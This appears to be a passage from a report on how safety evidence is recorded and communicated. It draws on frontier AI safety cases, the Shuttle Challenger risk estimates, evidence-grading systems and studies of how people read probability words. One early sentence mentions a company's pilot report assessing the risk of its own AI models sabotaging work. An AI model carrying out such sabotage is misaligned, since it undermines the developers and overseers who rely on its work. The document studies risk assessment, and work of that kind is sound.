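To leave out the safeguards, the developer would need more than 98% confidence that the model is harmless. In an argument with seven independent parts, that means about 99.7% confidence in each. If the evidence doesn't support that much confidence, adding the safeguards is reasonable even though the model is probably harmless. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work, rather than evidence that the model is harmless.

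OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It applied its safeguards for high biological risk even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold as an early warning. According to the DeepMind reviewers, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card contains the assumption that if a model stays below this threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. The tested model thus serves as an analogue for its successors. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level has to be larger than the progress between tests. That progress can be hard to predict, as the jump in Cybench scores during 2025 showed. The reviewers also note that developers are trying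 to improve some of the abilities in question because those abilities make a model more useful.

The companies express the strength of their evidence in words. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" a danger, and OpenAI said it lacked "definitive" evidence of one. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models called the risk very low but not completely negligible. The wording can vary even within one document. DeepMind's safety case describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm in its summary, but states in its diagram of the argument that the model "could not" cause such harm. Both claims rest on the same tests, but only the first leaves room for a small doubt.

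## How the strength of evidence is recorded and reported to decision makers

Safety claims reach decision makers in words such as "very unlikely" or as single numbers, and people who agree on the wording may disagree enormously about the risk. For example, after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Working engineers at NASA put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which is equivalent to launching a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one.

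### Which past rockets to count

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the Shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures. Feynman then asked which of those flights resembled a Shuttle launch. The last column of the table accounts for there being two boosters, because the failure of either could destroy the Shuttle.

| Rockets that count as similar | Failures per rocket | Failures per Shuttle launch |
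|---|---|---|
| All solid-fuel rockets on record | 1 in 25 | about 1 in 12 |
| Mature designs only | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Mature designs with specially selected and inspected parts | just below 1 in 100, at best | just below 1 in 50 |

Feynman thought that 1 in 1,000 per rocket was probably out of reach with the technology of the time.

Leaving out early failures makes sense only for a mature design. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* points out that new launch vehicles have failed much more often on early flights than risk analysts predicted, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle. The first row was therefore the better guide before the Shuttle's first launch in 1981. By 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, so the second row had become more reasonable.

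NASA had received a similar warning three years before the accident. A 1983 report for the US Air Force by Teledyne Energy Systems estimated one booster failure in every 35 Shuttle launches, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, which cited the Boston Globe. Risk analysts often call this a Bayesian estimate, but Edward Markey, the congressman who publicised it, said only that it used documented failure rates from Air Force, Navy and NASA missile programmes. The estimate implies a rate of about 1 in 70 for each booster, between Feynman's second and third rows. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, instead quotes the Air Force as finding a rate of "around one-in-a-hundred". That is close to 1 in 70 if it is per booster, but he does not say whether it is.

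NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, objected that such counts ignored advances in design and the extra safety margins of rockets that carry people. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reported his testimony to Congress, along with that of a federal panel that assessed launches carrying nuclear material. The panel had used an analysis of 1,903 earlier launches to settle on a booster failure rate of 1 in 1,000. One of its chairmen said they "couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as NASA's 1 in 100,000.

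The Shuttle's flights allow a rough test of these positions. If the boosters failed on one launch in 35, the Air Force's figure, the chance of 24 safe launches was about 50%, so the clean record before Challenger was no reason to reject that figure. The loss on the 25th launch was very strong evidence for it. The whole sequence is about 1,400 times as probable at 1 in 35 as at NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had given the Air Force's figure a 1% chance of being right, and NASA's 99%, should have raised the Air Force's to about 94% after the loss.

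Silveira's argument had some basis, however. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, and they worked on all 110 remaining flights. At a failure rate of 1 in 35, that record had only a 4% chance of occurring, so the redesigned boosters were probably safer than the older rockets. But those 110 flights only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 37.

### Why NASA rejected the higher estimates

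NASA's distrust of such figures went back to the Apollo moon programme. Jones writes that one analysis gave Apollo a less than 5% chance of success, and that NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Silveira told Congress that the results were so pessimistic that NASA threw the study away.

*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) says the estimates were pessimistic because analysts had used a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of a best estimate. The effect of this caution multiplies across subsystems. If a spacecraft has 100 essential parts that each work 99.9% of the time, all of them work on about 90% of missions, but an analyst who cautiously enters 99% for each part calculates only about 37%. When the missions succeeded, managers concluded that the whole method was unreliable.

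For the Shuttle, NASA made the opposite mistake. One study found that solid rockets had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA used its "engineering judgment" to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones quotes the Air Force's complaint that the analysts had collected failure data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". In other early studies, NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, including a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000 that no formal analysis supported, so those studies put the risk of losing a Shuttle at only 1 in several thousand.

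Managers preferred lists of critical parts. A part went into the top category if its failure alone could destroy the Shuttle, however improbable that failure was. The lists could not show where the risk was greatest, and later studies found that parts outside the top category could account for up to 30% of the risk. A review after the accident increased the number of critical items from 2,369 to 4,686.

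NASA's later estimates were much closer to the engineers'. A study for the launch of the Galileo space probe gave a median risk of 1 in 78 for the climb to orbit alone. A fuller study in 1995 put the risk for a whole mission between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. Near the end of the programme, NASA reviewed its history and concluded that the risk had fallen to 1 in 90, a tenth of the risk on the first flight, collectSPACE reported. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

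The look-back study implies a risk of about 1 in 9 for the first flight. If the risk had stayed that high, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger would have been only 6%, so the early crews were lucky, the risk fell quickly or the estimate is too high. The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time" how great the risk was. That is true of the exact figure, but Ullian's count and the Air Force report were already close enough to show that 1 in 100,000 was wrong.

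### What a usable record contains

Part of the confusion came from using the same number, 1 in 100,000, for different things. Silveira called it a "design objective". A NASA safety analysis used it as the probability of a booster failure, managers quoted it for the loss of a Shuttle, and another NASA estimate used it for the chance that a plutonium container would break open. Bryan O'Connor, who later ran Shuttle operations, remembered NASA's estimate for the loss of a Shuttle as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Feynman could not tell whether NASA meant that the probability of success was close to 1 or that it should be.

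A record of prior evidence should begin with an exact claim, including its unit and conditions of use. The wording of the claim also affects how much confidence a developer can have in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that a developer can make a strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", and have little confidence in it, or make a weaker claim with a numerical limit and have more confidence.

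For each item of evidence, the record needs to give the source and date, how closely the evidence resembles the new system (relevance), and how likely it is to be accurate (reliability). It also needs to name any other items that share data, authors or assumptions with this one, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice. It should state the prior that the evidence supports and the results that would change that prior. After the Challenger accident, an appendix to a National Academies review of Shuttle risk management similarly recommended a written rationale for each probability and, ideally, confidence limits.

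The table shows an invented entry for a new rocket with a single solid-fuel booster.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The booster's chance of failure is below 4% per launch, within its rated temperatures |
| Source and date | Public launch records of similar boosters, 1990–2025, collected in March 2026: 20 failures in 1,000 launches |
| Relevance | Moderate: same fuel and size, but a new type of seal |
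| Reliability | Good for explosions, poor for minor faults that nobody had to report |
| Dependence | The manufacturer's own estimate uses 600 of the same launches, so it is not a separate item |
| Prior | Beta(1, 49), a best estimate of 2%. Each old launch counts as a twentieth of a new one. Probability that the claim is true: 86% |
| What would change it | In 30 test firings: no failures raises 86% to 96%, one lowers it to 83%, two lower it to 62%. Any gas leaking past a seal counts as a failure |

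A reader who thinks the new seal makes the old launches less relevant can give them less weight and recalculate. The entry also counts each ground firing as equal to a launch, which gives the firings too much weight because a test stand does not reproduce the stresses of flight.

The dependence field should also include links between parts of the system that different people manage. In the early 1990s, a study of the Shuttle's heat shield found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to look first. It also found that insulation falling off the external fuel tank could damage the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted in 2001 that one NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles. Two years later, falling insulation broke the heat shield of the Shuttle Columbia, which disintegrated on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on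 board.

### Fixing the record before testing

If assessors decide what a result means only after seeing it, they can interpret almost any result as evidence of safety. On Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded O-rings, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In laboratory tests, a ring failed only when it was cut as deep as the full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He compared the claim to calling a bridge three times as strong as necessary after a beam had cracked a third of the way through under normal load.

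NASA also had a formula for the erosion, but some measurements were twice what it predicted. If the formula predicted erosion to a third of the radius, the actual depth could therefore have been two thirds, even if conditions were no worse than before. If NASA had recorded before the first flight that it expected no erosion, and that any erosion would count against the design, officials would have found it harder to present the damage as a margin of safety.

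The rules for the main engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. Aviation regulators certified an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failure, and NASA seems to have started with the same rule. Then cracks appeared in a set of blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. Engineers had last seen those blades without cracks at 1,100 seconds, so the original rule would have allowed about 550 seconds.

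Officials defended the higher limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Eventually some argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that this might turn out to be safe, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and no blade had broken off, but nobody had shown that cracks always grow slowly enough.

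Tests often produce unexpected results, so assessors must be able to revise the record. They can add a dated amendment with their reasons and leave the original entry in place. A reader can then see whether the standard changed before or after the result came in. For the same reason, the FDA wants sponsors to fix their priors before a drug trial.

### Four systems for grading evidence

Several organisations have standard ways to summarise evidence for people who will not read the full record. Medical guideline writers, including those at the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. For the effects of a treatment, randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. The raters then lower the rating for any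 of five reasons:

- The studies have flaws that could bias their results.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- The evidence is indirect, for example because it concerns different patients.
- The estimate is imprecise.
- Studies with unwelcome results may have gone unpublished.

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Prior evidence from an analogue is always indirect to some degree, so it rarely keeps a high rating.

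The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tells its scientists to weigh each line of evidence by its reliability, relevance and consistency with the others. They then combine all the uncertainties they can identify into one probability, or a range of probabilities, for the conclusion. If they can give neither, they should report the question as inconclusive.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports confidence and likelihood on separate scales. Confidence ranges from very low to very high and is based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. The National Research Council proposed a similar separation for assessing warheads.

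US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. They may not state both in the same sentence, because a reader could easily mistake "high confidence" for "very probable". They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and explain any change from earlier judgements.

These organisations use many of the same words with different meanings.

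| Term | IPCC | EFSA | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |

The next table applies each system to the invented booster. GRADE was designed for medicine, so this use goes beyond its intended purpose. GRADE lets observational records start at high when the question is how often something happens, so the booster evidence starts there, then loses one level for being indirect and one for being imprecise.

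| System | How it would express the finding |
|---|---|
| GRADE | The booster may fail on about 2% of launches (low certainty) |
| EFSA | There is an 86% probability (likely) that the chance of failure is below 4% per launch |
| IPCC | It is likely that the chance of failure is below 4% per launch (medium confidence) |
| ICD 203 | It is very likely that the chance of failure is below 4% per launch. Confidence in this judgement is low, because the evidence comes from other boosters |

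EFSA and the IPCC would call the 86% probability "likely", while an intelligence analyst would call it "very likely". The low and medium confidence ratings are also judgements, and another assessor could justify different ones.

None of these likelihood scales suits rare disasters. The lowest term on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. NASA's engineers and managers could both have used it, even though their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. The ICD 203 scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for the managers' figure. Assessors therefore have to report probabilities this small as numbers.

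### What readers think the words mean

Writers have long known that words for probability mislead. In 1951 US intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a probability of about 65%. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Patients also misread official terms for drug risks. In European drug leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of users. *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) asked 120 people taking statins to estimate their risk of a side effect. Some read a verbal description of the risk and others read a percentage.

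| Side effect | Figure supplied | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2% |

The percentages reduced the exaggeration, but people who had read "0.04%" still gave an average estimate about 50 times too high. However, a few very high answers can raise an average a lot when the true figure is so small.

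In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers typically placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, overestimating the chance of "very unlikely" outcomes and underestimating the chance of "very likely" ones. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their answers closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was much the same in every country.

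Readers are much more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when its numerical range appears beside it in the sentence. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second group could click to open a table of definitions, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a fourth had no definitions. Interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time with the range in brackets. The table and the pop-up definitions brought no substantial improvement, so a glossary at the back of a safety report probably won't help much.

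A third of the interpretations were still wrong when the sentence included the range. These studies also tested only how people, mostly members of the public, interpret single sentences. They do not show whether a regulator who has the correct number makes a better decision.

### Charts and executives

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving executives a chart with at least four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In its example, the numerical confidence is low, and the paper expects that an executive would rightly ask why. The paper also suggests a curve showing the probability of each level of damage. An evaluator could add a signed statement that explains why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove them wrong.

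These are proposals, and the paper recommends testing them in randomised trials with their intended readers. There is some evidence that a well-chosen chart improves decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus. The best display showed 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time. People who used it earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Written probabilities were less helpful, and their effect depended on which probability the designers chose to state.

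Catching a bus is a repeated choice with quick feedback, but an executive may approve a dangerous system only once. The advantage of dots is also smaller for rare events. With 50 dots, the smallest nonzero probability a chart can show is 2%, so showing a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster would take at least 1,000 dots.

Closer evidence comes from survey experiments with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who received words, the opposite of what many officials had feared. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate.

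Some officials leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. It did so only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

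The advice on AI safety cases also favours negative framing, such as "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because positive wording can encourage people to take risks. Using only the negative wording would push decision makers towards caution without telling them. Giving both versions leaves the decision to the person responsible for it.

### Hidden disagreement and false precision

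Summary scales can hide a dispute. Shuttle engineers and managers gave estimates of the chance of failure of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 respectively. The average of the two is about 1 in 200, or about 1 in 3,200 if their logarithms are averaged instead. Neither group believed either figure, and a reader who saw only the average would not know there was a disagreement to investigate.

When experts disagree about a risk, the simplest way to report it is to print each estimate with its reasons, as Feynman did for the Shuttle's main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman also set out his own calculation, so anyone who disagreed could point to the step they rejected. The engines had failed seriously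 about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds, which is equivalent to 500 missions for one engine. This gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems NASA already knew about but had not solved.

The other common objection is that a figure such as 86% looks more exact than the evidence allows. Silveira argued something similar when he preferred engineering judgement to calculation. But he still gave a number, 1 in 100,000, and it was harder to challenge because there was no calculation behind it. NASA's managers had plenty of what the National Academies appendix called psychological confidence, which is "a matter of good feeling", as distinct from engineering confidence, which follows from evidence by fixed rules.

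Vague terms can also discard information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world events. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those of ICD 203, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The tournament's questions had known answers within months, so the result supports precise numbers only where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Nobody can score hundreds of estimates of the chance that a new reactor or AI model will cause a catastrophe. For those estimates, a range with the reasons for it is easier to defend than a single percentage, and if experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, the range has to include them all.
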